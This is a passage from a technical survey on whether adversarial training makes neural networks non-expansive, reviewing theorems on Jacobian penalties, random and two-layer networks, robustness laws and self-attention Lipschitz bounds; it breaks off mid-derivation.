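Adversarial training lowers a network's gain because the loss it minimises grows with the gain. The most precise form of this argument is a theorem by Roth and colleagues that one version of adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the Jacobian. Such a penalty can explain why gains fall, but it does not keep them at or below one. Other theorems concern random or two-layer networks, and most are about robust accuracy, not gain.

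### Why adversarial training penalises gain

Suppose that the whole perturbation ball around a training input $x$ lies inside one linear region. The network then satisfies $F(x+\delta)=F(x)+J\delta$ for every perturbation $\delta$ in the ball, so the largest output change is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\| = \varepsilon\,\|J\|.$$

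Here $\|J\|$ is the operator norm of the Jacobian, its largest gain in the chosen norms. In the Euclidean case it is the spectral norm. Any training objective that includes the largest output change in the ball therefore includes a multiple of $\|J\|$.

The standard objective contains the highest loss in the ball instead. Take a two-class network with a single score $s$ that is positive for the correct class, and let $w$ be the gradient of the score. The worst perturbation points against $w$ and lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, so the adversarial cross-entropy loss is

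$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s-\varepsilon\|w\|)}\big).$$

If the score stays the same, a higher gain $\|w\|$ raises the loss. But training can also lower the loss by increasing the score and the gain together. With $s=2$, $\|w\|=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the worst score in the ball is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Tripling the network's output triples the gain to 6, yet the worst score rises to 3 and the loss falls to 0.05. Once the network classifies the whole ball correctly, scaling up its output always lowers the loss. Adversarial training therefore penalises gain only relative to margin, the ratio that determines the certified radius.

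With more than two classes, the penalty also depends on how confident the network is. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $g=p-e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Since cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, the adversarial loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at least $\varepsilon\|J^\top g\|$ in the Euclidean case. The length of $g$ is at most $\sqrt2$ times the total probability the network gives to wrong classes. If the network gives the correct class 99% probability, $g$ is no longer than about 0.014, so this guaranteed penalty is tiny even if $J$ is large. The actual loss can rise faster as the perturbation reduces the network's confidence.

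### How an attack finds the direction of highest gain

Roth and colleagues analyse an attack that maximises the distance between the logits of the original and the perturbed input. In Euclidean norms it works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation $\delta$, because the distance has no gradient at $\delta=0$.
2. Compute the output change $J\delta$ and scale it to length one, which gives a direction $u$ among the logits.
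3. Multiply by the transposed Jacobian. The result, $J^\top u$, is the input direction that increases the output along $u$ fastest.
4. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, move back into the ball if necessary, and return to step 2.

If the step is extremely large, the old perturbation is negligible next to it, and moving back into the ball leaves a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction $J^\top u$. Each round then replaces $\delta$ with a multiple of $J^\top J\delta$, which is one round of the power method. Multiplying by $J^\top J$ scales the part of $\delta$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, the ratio of the part along the top direction to the part along the second grows by a factor of 9/4 per round, or more than 3,000 in ten rounds. The perturbation soon points almost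 exactly along the direction that the network stretches most.

### The equivalence theorem

The theorem of Roth and colleagues measures perturbations in the $p$-norm and logit changes in the $q$-norm, where $p$ and $q$ can each be 1, 2 or infinity. It has three conditions:

- The perturbation ball around $x$ lies inside one linear region.
- The attack's step size $\alpha$ tends to infinity.
- The attack maximises the $q$-norm of the difference between the logits of the original and the perturbed input.

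Adversarial training with this attack is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the operator norm $\|J(x)\|_{p,q}$, which the power method computes. The proof shows that the two methods update the perturbation in the same way and that their objectives agree:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_q\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}\Big].$$

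Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ weights the adversarial term. This objective is closer to TRADES than to the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, which has no separate term for the unperturbed input.

The equivalence does not guarantee that either method finds the true operator norm. In Euclidean norms, the power method converges to it from almost every starting point. For perturbations in the maximum norm and output changes measured by the sum of their absolute values, which are the norms that Yang and colleagues used, computing the operator norm is NP-hard. No known efficient algorithm solves the problem for every matrix, and the iteration can get stuck. Consider

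$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5\\-0.5&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The perturbation $(1,1)$ produces the output change $(1.5,\,1.5)$, whose entries sum to 3, and the iteration then keeps returning to $(1,1)$. The perturbation $(1,-1)$ produces $(2.5,\,-2.5)$, whose absolute values sum to 5. The attack and the penalty would therefore both use a norm of 3 when the true value is 5. With only ten logits, it is still practical to calculate these norms exactly by going through all 1,024 ways of giving the logits plus or minus signs and, for each one, adding up the absolute slopes of the signed sum.

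### What is missing for a proof of non-expansiveness

A penalty sets no ceiling. If training found the exact minimum of the objective, increasing $\lambda\varepsilon$ could never increase the average Jacobian norm over the training data, but that norm could settle anywhere. Suppose the score is $f(x)=wx$ and the training inputs are 1 and −1, with their signs as labels. This network is linear everywhere, so the first condition of the theorem holds for every radius. The objective is $\log(1+e^{-w})+\lambda\varepsilon w$ for non-negative $w$, and for $\lambda\varepsilon$ below one half its minimum is at

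$$w=\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda\varepsilon}-1\Big).$$

For $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gain is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. It drops to one only when $\lambda\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.27, and this threshold depends on the training inputs.

In practice, attacks also fall short of the inner maximum. Roth and colleagues' experiments used ten steps, each a fifth of the ball's radius, instead of infinitely large ones. When an attack falls short, training penalises an underestimate of the operator norm.

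The same experiments used cross-entropy, which, unlike the theorem's loss, depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same function to every logit therefore changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. For example, adding 1,000 times the first pixel value to every logit of a ten-class network with a small gain raises the gain to about 3,160 but leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. The theorem's loss would penalise this heavily. A low adversarial cross-entropy thus cannot by itself bound the gain of the raw logits. A proof would have to consider differences between logits or show that training never adds such a function.

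The objective is also an average over training inputs only, so the Jacobian norm could remain large at some of them. The theorem does not bound the norm at test images or at points between images.

Perhaps the most restrictive condition is that the ball lies in one linear region. A region's borders are where a ReLU's input is zero and the unit switches on or off. If that input has value $a$ and gradient $r$ at $x$, the border is $|a|/\|r\|$ away from $x$. The smallest of these distances is the radius of the largest ball that crosses no border. If a network had 100,000 units, with distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest border would typically be about 0.00001 away. Roth and colleagues observed that the correspondence held approximately at their training radius of 1.75. But they called a proof across region borders "highly nontrivial", because the effect of a crossing depends on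 the exact weights and on which units are active.

### A conditional bound on the gain

The linear case does give one exact statement. If $c$ is the true largest output change from the centre of a perturbation ball, and the network is linear throughout that ball, then

$$\|J\|=\frac{c}{\varepsilon}.$$

The same matrix $J$ describes the change between any two points in the ball, so the gain between them is at most $c/\varepsilon$. The network is therefore non-expansive on the ball exactly when $c\le\varepsilon$. If the radius is 0.5 and the output changes by at most 2, the largest gain is 4.

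An attack gives only a lower bound on $c$, so it cannot prove that $c\le\varepsilon$. The hard part is proving the linearity. Once that is done, the attack isn't necessary in Euclidean norms, because standard software can compute the singular values of $J$.

The bound tolerates small departures from linearity. Suppose that the Jacobian at almost every point of the ball differs from the Jacobian at the centre by at most $\eta$ in operator norm. The output change then differs from its linear prediction by at most $\eta\varepsilon$, so the Jacobian norm at the centre is at most $c/\varepsilon+\eta$, and every gain in the ball is at most

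$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon}+2\eta.$$

For the function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ on a ball of radius 0.1, $c/\varepsilon$ is at most 0.2, but $\eta$ can be as large as 20. Roth and colleagues measured near-linearity in a sample of directions, which suggests that adversarially trained networks have a much smaller $\eta$ near test images. A proof would need a certified upper bound on $\eta$, and a method that could provide one could usually bound the Jacobian norm directly.

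### Networks with random weights

Theorists can say more about networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. Mean-field theory treats the values inside a very wide random network as Gaussian. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) applies this theory to networks with $L$ trainable layers of width $N$, placed between two fixed random matrices that adjust the input and output dimensions. The trainable weights have variance $\sigma^2/N$. The analysis covers plain networks and residual networks, whose shortcuts add a layer's input to its output.

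For ReLU networks, let $\omega=\sigma^2/2$ without shortcuts and $\omega=1+\sigma^2/2$ with them. Kumano and colleagues show that at any fixed input, the entries of the Jacobian are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $\omega^L/d$. They then derive an upper bound on the largest output change in a perturbation ball:

$$\varepsilon\,\beta\,\omega^{L/2}.$$

Dividing this result by $\varepsilon$ does bound the gain between the centre and any other point of the ball. The factor $\beta$ depends on the norms. In Euclidean norms it is $1+\sqrt{K/d}$, or 1.06 for small colour photographs in ten classes. A plain network with $\sigma^2=2$ has $\omega=1$, so its bound is 1.06 at every depth. With the maximum norm for both perturbations and outputs, $\beta$ is $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ and the bound for the same network is 44. With shortcuts, $\omega$ is always above one, so the Euclidean bound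 cannot prove that a residual network is non-expansive.

To study training, Kumano and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with this upper bound. They also assume that the weights remain independent and Gaussian early in training, and that the ordinary loss has no systematic effect on their variance. The variance of a plain ReLU network's weights then falls linearly with training time $t$:

$$\sigma^2(t)=\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon\,\beta\,\omega(0)^{L/2-1}}{2N}\,t\Big)\,\sigma^2(0).$$

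For $L=20$, $N=256$, $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\omega(0)=1$, the formula gives a drop in $\omega$ of about 10% by $t=160$. Kumano and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable up to that time in one setting. The reduction compounds over 20 layers, so the Euclidean bound falls from 1.06 to 0.37.

Of the results here, this one comes closest to deriving non-expansiveness from adversarial training. But the substituted loss grows with the weight variance, so we should expect minimising it to shrink the weights. The argument also covers only the start of training, while the weights are still close to their random initial values, and it holds for typical random initial weights, not for a given trained network.

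In a plain network, the factor that lowers the gain also weakens the training signal. The mean squared gradient at the first layer is $\omega^L$ times that at the last layer, or about an eighth in the example. Kumano and colleagues prove that this can make deep, narrow plain networks untrainable, and that greater width helps. In their experiments, a 20-layer network of width 256 failed to train at $\varepsilon=0.3$, while one of width 512 succeeded. Residual networks remain trainable in the theory. Kumano and colleagues also prove that adversarial training reduces a plain network's Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of capacity, and that this reduction grows with the square of the depth divided by the width.

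The mean-field calculation describes the Jacobian at one input at a time, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on its largest value over all inputs. The results of Dirksen and colleagues on random networks without constant terms show how this maximum grows with depth. If the width is at least of the order of $dL^6\ln(eL)$, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, within fixed factors of

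$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)},$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. For the $p$-norm with $p\ge2$, $\sqrt d$ becomes $d^{\,1-1/p}$. In the maximum norm the constant is thus of the order of $d$ itself. The lower bounds hold for any constant terms. For common random choices of these terms, the upper bound grows with the square root of the depth.

Most of the difference between this result and the mean-field bound of about one comes from the output scale. Kumano and colleagues scale their outputs to be smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. After correcting for this, a typical gradient has length about one in both analyses. The remaining difference is the factor $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which is about 2 for 20 layers, up to a constant. It reflects how much larger the gradient is at the steepest input than at a typical one. Because this factor grows with depth, the mean-field bound cannot limit the gain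 over the whole input space for very deep networks.

Dirksen and colleagues' results also show how much the alignment between layers matters. In sufficiently wide networks, the map from the input to the last hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant below a fixed number. The final layer has a norm of about $\sqrt N$, so multiplying the two constants gives a bound of order $\sqrt N$. At the width the theorem requires, this bound exceeds the true constant by a factor of at least order $L^3$, or around 1,000 for ten layers.

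These theorems are about gain, but they apply to networks before training. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work. They cite an extension to trained networks with smooth activation functions, which applies when the weights barely change during training.

### What gradient training finds in two-layer networks

Training may fail to find a robust, non-expansive network even when one exists for the dataset. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this can happen with ordinary training. Their training inputs come from two classes, have length $\sqrt d$, and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

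They first construct a robust two-layer ReLU network by hand, with one hidden unit for each training example. If the inner product of any two examples is at most $\rho d$ in absolute value, where $\rho$ is a constant below one, the network outputs 1 or −1 at each example. Within a distance of $(1-\rho)\sqrt d/4$ only that example's unit is active. The network is linear there, with a slope of

$$\frac{2}{(1-\rho)\sqrt d},$$

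so its output changes by at most one half and keeps its sign. For perpendicular inputs with 3,072 values, the slope is 0.036. This network is non-expansive around every training example, with a wide margin to spare.

Ordinary training does not find a network like this. Vardi and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. Once such a network classifies the training data with a low enough loss, its weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem of giving every example a margin of at least one with the smallest possible weights. At every such stationary point, adding or subtracting the same vector $z$ flips the prediction for every training example. If the two classes are reasonably balanced, the length of $z$ is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is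 the number of examples. For nearly perpendicular data with $m$ proportional to $d$, a perturbation of constant length is therefore enough to flip the predictions, while the robust network withstands perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt d$.

Though the theorem is about robustness, it also implies a statement about gain. At the stationary point, the perturbation moves the output from at least 1 to at most −1, or the reverse, so the gain is at least $2/\|z\|$. During actual training, the gain grows without limit along with the weights. The theorem assumes that

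$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3\,(\max_{i\ne j}|\langle x_i,x_j\rangle|+1)},$$

which restricts it to small datasets. An extension allows larger ones if few examples lie exactly on the margin, and in experiments the same perturbation changed almost all predictions on much larger datasets too.

Adversarial training can do better, at least as measured by robust loss or accuracy. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with low robust training loss exists close to a random starting point, and that adversarial training reaches such a network. The required width and number of iterations grow polynomially with the input dimension and with the number of training examples divided by the target loss. The theorem bounds the loss on perturbed training examples but does not bound the gain.

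Li and Li (2024) analyze the training process in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. In their model, an image consists of patches, and each class has two patterns. The robust pattern is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust pattern is weak but appears in many, like the texture of its fur. All patterns are perpendicular to each other. The network has two layers and a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero, so early in training, how fast the network learns a pattern depends on the cube of the pattern's strength, summed over the patches where it appears.

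In one of Li and Li's simulations, the robust pattern has strength 2 in one patch, and the non-robust pattern has strength 1 in 15 patches. The cubed strengths sum to 8 for the robust pattern and 15 for the non-robust one, so ordinary training learns the non-robust pattern first. Once it has, the loss is low and learning nearly stops. Li and Li prove that the resulting network classifies new images correctly but misclassifies almost all of them when they are perturbed.

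In adversarial training, the network also learns the non-robust pattern faster at first, because the attack takes a single gradient step, which stays small until the network has learned something. Once the perturbations reach their full size of 1.2, they can erase the non-robust pattern, which has strength 1, but leave at least 0.8 of the robust pattern, which has strength 2. The network then stops learning the non-robust pattern and continues learning the robust one. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise.

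Li and Li prove that the trained network classifies every training image correctly under all perturbations in the ball, not just those an attack finds, and that its robust error on new images tends to zero as the patch dimension grows. The theorem does not bound the gain. In their example of a robust solution, each class has a single filter, equal to the class's robust pattern multiplied by a number $\gamma$, and the loss approaches its minimum as $\gamma$ tends to infinity. For typical images, the slope along the robust pattern is $\gamma$, so it also tends to infinity. The theorem does not cover deep networks or training with multi-step attacks.

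### Generalisation bounds

A network that is robust on its training data may still fail on new data. Generalisation bounds limit how much larger its error can be on new data than on the training data. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) prove such bounds for three attacks, including projected gradient ascent, in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. Each bound applies only to error under the attack for which it was proved.

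These bounds take the layers' spectral norms as given. Even without an attack, the bound grows with the layer-product bound on the network's gain, and an attack adds terms of the same kind. A network with small spectral norms gets a better guarantee, but the theorem does not show that adversarial training produces small norms. Farnia and colleagues therefore limit the norms during adversarial training. For one network on CIFAR-10, this raised test accuracy under the three attacks by 4 to 11 percentage points.

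The proof assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, and a loss whose gradient with respect to the input never falls below some $\kappa>0$ near the data. The second assumption fits poorly with successful training, because the gradient of the loss approaches zero as a network becomes confident and insensitive to perturbations. The bound grows without limit as $\kappa$ shrinks.

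*Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and Jia, 2020) bounds the difference between training and test loss for a network that is already robust. Wen, Li and Jia assume that the margin falls steadily along the straight line from an input to the nearest decision boundary. Their bound, which they acknowledge may be loose, uses the smallest singular value of each layer, while a limit on gain would need the largest. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial training pushed the margins towards zero, which fits the small logits of many robust networks.

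One of their lemmas concerns gain. They split the straight segment between two inputs at the boundaries of the linear regions and claim that the distance between the two outputs equals the sum of the lengths of the output changes along the pieces. The sum is only an upper bound on that distance, because the changes can point in different directions. For example, the layer that maps a number $x$ to $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ takes −1 to $(0,1)$ and 1 to $(1,0)$. These outputs are $\sqrt2$ apart, but the path between them has length 2. The upper bound is still enough to limit the gain.

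## Results showing that a robust network can still be expansive

Robustness does not make a network non-expansive, because a classifier can withstand every perturbation up to a fixed size and still have an arbitrarily large gain. If such a classifier is also confident about two nearby inputs from different classes, its gain must exceed one somewhere between them. These results rule out the strongest versions of the non-expansiveness claim, but not the weaker ones.

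### Large gains away from the data

Liang and Huang proved that a network can have 100% robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. They assume that any two inputs from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the perturbation balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them never touch. This assumption is realistic for images, since Yang and colleagues found that the training and test images of CIFAR-10 satisfy it for $\varepsilon$ well above the usual values.

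The classifier in the proof outputs a single number and predicts the class whose label (1, 2, 3 and so on) is nearest. The construction has four steps:

1. Put a perturbation ball around every possible input and define a target function that equals the correct label throughout each ball. Because balls from different classes are separated, this function is continuous on their union.
2. Add two boxes away from all the balls. Set the target to −1.1 on one box and 0.1 on the other.
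3. Choose a network that stays within 0.1 of the target on all the balls and both boxes. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that one exists. The network predicts the correct class everywhere in the balls, so its robust accuracy is 100%.
4. Repeat this with the boxes closer together. The outputs at their nearest corners always differ by at least 1, so if the corners are 0.001 apart, the gain between them is at least 1,000.

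Liang and Huang put the data in the cube of points with coordinates between 0 and 1, and the boxes where coordinates are between 2 and 4. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, no image lies in either box, so the proof as written does not refute non-expansiveness on the set of valid images. Shrinking the two boxes and moving them into the cube fixes this. Separated balls cannot fill the cube, so the boxes fit in the gaps between them.

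The gain can also be large inside the balls. If the margin is at least 1 throughout them, adding a steep ripple of height 0.1, like the earlier sine function, to one logit doesn't change any predictions there. Perfect robust accuracy therefore doesn't imply non-expansiveness, even on the balls.

All these networks are built by hand, and there is no evidence that adversarial training would produce them, so they don't refute the claim that training leads to low gains near the data. That claim is also compatible with perfect robustness, because the target function in the proof is constant on each ball, so its gain there is zero.

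### Confident predictions on close inputs

Between classes, a gain above one is sometimes unavoidable. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with different labels $i$ and $j$, and suppose a network classifies both correctly with margins $M_1$ and $M_2$. Logit $i$ leads logit $j$ by at least $M_1$ at $x_1$ and trails it by at least $M_2$ at $x_2$. The difference between the two logits therefore changes by at least $M_1+M_2$ from one input to the other. As in the margin certificate, a change in the difference between two logits is at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the full output change. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* uses this to prove that

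$$M_1+M_2\le\sqrt2\,\|F(x_1)-F(x_2)\|.$$

For a non-expansive network, this gives

$$M_1+M_2\le\sqrt2\,\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

Suppose that the inputs are 4 apart and that a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 99% in both cases. Each margin is then $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6, and the two add up to 9.2. A non-expansive network allows at most $4\sqrt2$, or about 5.7. The gain between the inputs must be at least

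$$\frac{9.19}{4\sqrt2}\approx1.62.$$

With more classes, the required gain can only rise, because the remaining 1% of the probability is divided among the other classes. If it is divided equally among nine classes, each margin is about 6.8 and the gain is at least 2.4.

The expansion does not have to occur near either input. In the two-class example, the outputs must be at least 6.5 apart. If the network is non-expansive within 0.5 of each input, those two segments of the line between the inputs contribute at most 1 to the output distance. The remaining 3 units of the line must contribute at least 5.5, which requires a gain of at least 1.83. Keeping the gain low near the data therefore makes the transition between classes steeper.

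Ordinary networks can far exceed the limit. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* reports an average margin of 68.3 for a network trained on MNIST without constraints on its weights. Two MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart, so if images of two different digits both have this margin, the gain between them is at least 3.4. The paper's main MNIST network, in which each logit is a non-expansive function of the image, had an average margin of 2.8.

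This limit applies to confidence, not accuracy. A non-expansive network can still classify both inputs in the example correctly, with margins of up to 2.83 each, which corresponds to a probability of about 94%. Rescaling the logits of an expansive classifier also preserves its predictions. In regression, by contrast, the output values matter. Liang and Huang give the example of the function $1/x$, which falls from 2 to 1 between 0.5 and 1. A non-expansive function can change by at most 0.5 over that interval, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one end.

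### Where expansion concentrates

In ordinarily trained networks, gains do tend to be largest between classes. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treat a network as a dynamical system in which each layer is one step in time. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, the largest exponent at an input $x$ is

$$\lambda(x)=\frac1L\ln\|J_L(x)\|,$$

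where $J_L$ is the Jacobian of the map from the input to the last hidden layer. An exponent of zero means a local gain of one, and a positive exponent means expansion. Since the exponent is a rate per layer, even small values matter in deep networks. With 16 layers, an exponent of 0.1 corresponds to a gain of about 5.

Storm and colleagues first trained networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. Ridges of large positive exponents formed along the decision boundary. They were sharpest in deep, narrow networks and gradually disappeared as the layers became wider. The gain on the ridge levelled off as depth increased. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to change its output by about one across the typical distance between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary. The same constraint limits the margins.

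The MNIST network had 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each and reached an accuracy of 98.88%. The exponents were very small or negative at the centres of the clusters formed by the ten digits, and much larger between the clusters. As an attack turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose when the image approached the boundary and then fell. These networks had only ordinary training, so the experiments do not show how adversarial training changes the ridges.

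Whether a ridge exists can depend on which output we measure. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove this in *Dynamics to decision* for two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Let $D$ be the distance between the class means, $r$ the signed distance of an input from the best possible decision boundary, and $\alpha=D/\sigma^2$. The table gives the optimal classifier's gain, with numerical values for $D=4$ and $\sigma=1$.

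| Output | Value | Gain | At the boundary | At a class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$ | $\frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\frac{\alpha r}{2}$ | 1 | 0.0013 |
| Logit, squared-error training | $\tanh\frac{\alpha r}{2}$ | $\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\frac{\alpha r}{2}$ | 2 | 0.0027 |
| Logit, cross-entropy training | $\alpha r$ | $\alpha$ | 4 | 4 |

The function $\mathrm{sech}^2$ equals one at zero and falls rapidly on both sides, so the probability and the squared-error logit, which is trained towards targets of 1 and −1, have their highest gain at the boundary. The cross-entropy logit has the same gain everywhere, even at the centre of each class. All three outputs give the same decision boundary, but in this example the probability is non-expansive everywhere and the cross-entropy logit is expansive everywhere.

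Adversarial training lowers that constant gain but need not bring it down to one. If the score is a multiple of $r$, the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves each input straight towards the boundary, or further past it if the input is already on the wrong side. Minimising the adversarial loss is then the same as minimising the ordinary loss for classes whose means are $2\varepsilon$ closer together, so the optimal gain becomes

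$$\frac{D-2\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, setting $\varepsilon=0.5$ lowers the gain from 4 to 3. The gain falls to 1 only at $\varepsilon=1.5$, when a perturbation can move a typical input three quarters of the way to the boundary.

With three or more classes, the boundary can even be a local minimum of the gain. Panahi and colleagues consider three Gaussian classes whose means are equally far apart. On the boundary between two of them, both have the same probability $a$. The gain of the probabilities peaks on the boundary if $a$ is above about 0.379. Close to the point where all three classes meet, $a$ is below that value, and the gain is lower on the boundary than just beside it.

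Hidden layers can also expand distances in directions that have no effect on the prediction. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden values, $\tanh(x_1)$ and $\tanh(2(x_1-1))$. The classifier uses only the first. The hidden layer's gain is 1.01 at the decision boundary, $x_1=0$, and 2.04 at $x_1=1$, although the gain of the first value has fallen to 0.42 there. A map of hidden-layer gains, like the one Storm and colleagues measured, therefore does not always show where the output is sensitive.

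Probabilities and some logits may still be non-expansive near the data. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* measured average Jacobian norms on 1,000 MNIST test images for two networks. Each logit in these networks is non-expansive, but the full output can still have a gain above one. The average norm was 1.05 without adversarial training and 0.83 with it. An average below one does not rule out expansion at some images, and the constraint on the logits had already brought the average close to one without adversarial training.

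### The law of robustness

A network that has too few parameters for its training data may also need a large Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound for networks with a single output that fit $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each. The main assumptions are:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that the values of any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stay close to their average, with typical deviations of order $L/\sqrt d$. Examples are random points on a sphere of radius one and suitably scaled Gaussian inputs. Mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.
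- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise with average variance $\sigma^2>0$, which no function of the input can predict.
- The network has $p$ adjustable parameters of limited size, and its output changes by a limited amount when they change.
- The mean squared training error is at least $\tau$ below $\sigma^2$, so the network has fitted some of the noise.

With high probability, every such network then has a Lipschitz constant of at least

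$$L\gtrsim\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The full theorem also requires $d$ to be large enough.

The proof idea is simplest for random labels of 1 and −1. A function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant on most inputs, so it cannot be close to both 1 and −1 on large parts of the distribution. The probability that a given function fits all $n$ random examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, if we ignore logarithmic factors in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least on the order of $nd/p$.

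CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. For a network with 10 million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 3.9. Bringing this down to one would take about 154 million parameters. These numbers leave out the unknown constants, the logarithms and the factor $\tau/\sigma$.

The input scale changes the conclusion, however. The theorem assumes inputs scaled to a length or diameter of about one, whereas images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube with a diameter of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. Measured in pixel values, the lower bound is 3.9/55, or about 0.07. If the score had to reach 4.6 and −4.6 instead of 1 and −1, the bound would still be only about 0.33. More generally, for labels of 1 and −1, it becomes

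$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}=\sqrt{\frac np},$$

which exceeds one only if the network has fewer parameters than training examples. On this scale, the law does not rule out non-expansiveness for image classifiers of the usual size.

Real images also satisfy the assumptions only loosely. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing the number of pixels with a much smaller effective dimension, since images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. For MNIST, they estimate that robust networks need between 1 and 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images rather than the Lipschitz constant.

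The law applies to adversarially trained networks because the adversarial loss is never lower than the ordinary loss, so a network whose adversarial training error is below the noise level has fitted some of the noise. The law no longer applies if training stops before the error falls that low. A large enough model can also avoid the conflict between fitting noise and keeping the Lipschitz constant small. For typical inputs on the sphere, Bubeck and Sellke fit any labels between −1 and 1 with a sum of smooth bumps, one around each training input. This takes $n(d+1)$ parameters and keeps the Lipschitz constant below a fixed number.

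The limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks, since Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks with $m$ hidden units, Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves a bound of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to one logarithmic factor, without limiting the weights. The proof covers ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Each ReLU unit creates a kink along a hyperplane, and units with the same hyperplane can be merged. At most points on that hyperplane, no other unit has a kink that could cancel the merged unit's kink. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can jump by at most $2L$, which limits the size of each merged unit. Huge weights therefore cannot produce a richer set of functions without raising $L$.

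The isoperimetry assumption matters more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general input distributions, on the order of $n$ parameters may be enough, instead of $nd$. A lower bound on the gain that holds for arbitrary bounded distributions is only of order $n^{1/d}$, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same order for adversarial losses over the full class of functions. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so this bound barely constrains the gain.

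The Lipschitz constant depends on the output scale, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the law for the average distance between inputs and the decision boundary. The result covers a finite set of classifiers, and $p$ now denotes the logarithm of their number. When $p$ is at least $n$, the classifiers that fit the noise have an average distance at most on the order of $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. If $p$ is close to $n$, this bound is about $1/\sqrt d$ for inputs of length one. Rescaling the output can therefore make a small model that fits noisy labels non-expansive, but its predictions remain fragile.

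### Attention on unbounded inputs

Transformers face a further obstacle that does not depend on the training data. Their attention layers replace each vector in a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. In standard dot-product attention, the weights come from a softmax over the products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs in any $p$-norm, unless some of its weight matrices are zero.

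The reason is already visible when each token is a single number. For $N$ tokens and a learned constant $a$, the output at position $i$ is

$$f_i=\sum_{j=1}^N P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}.$$

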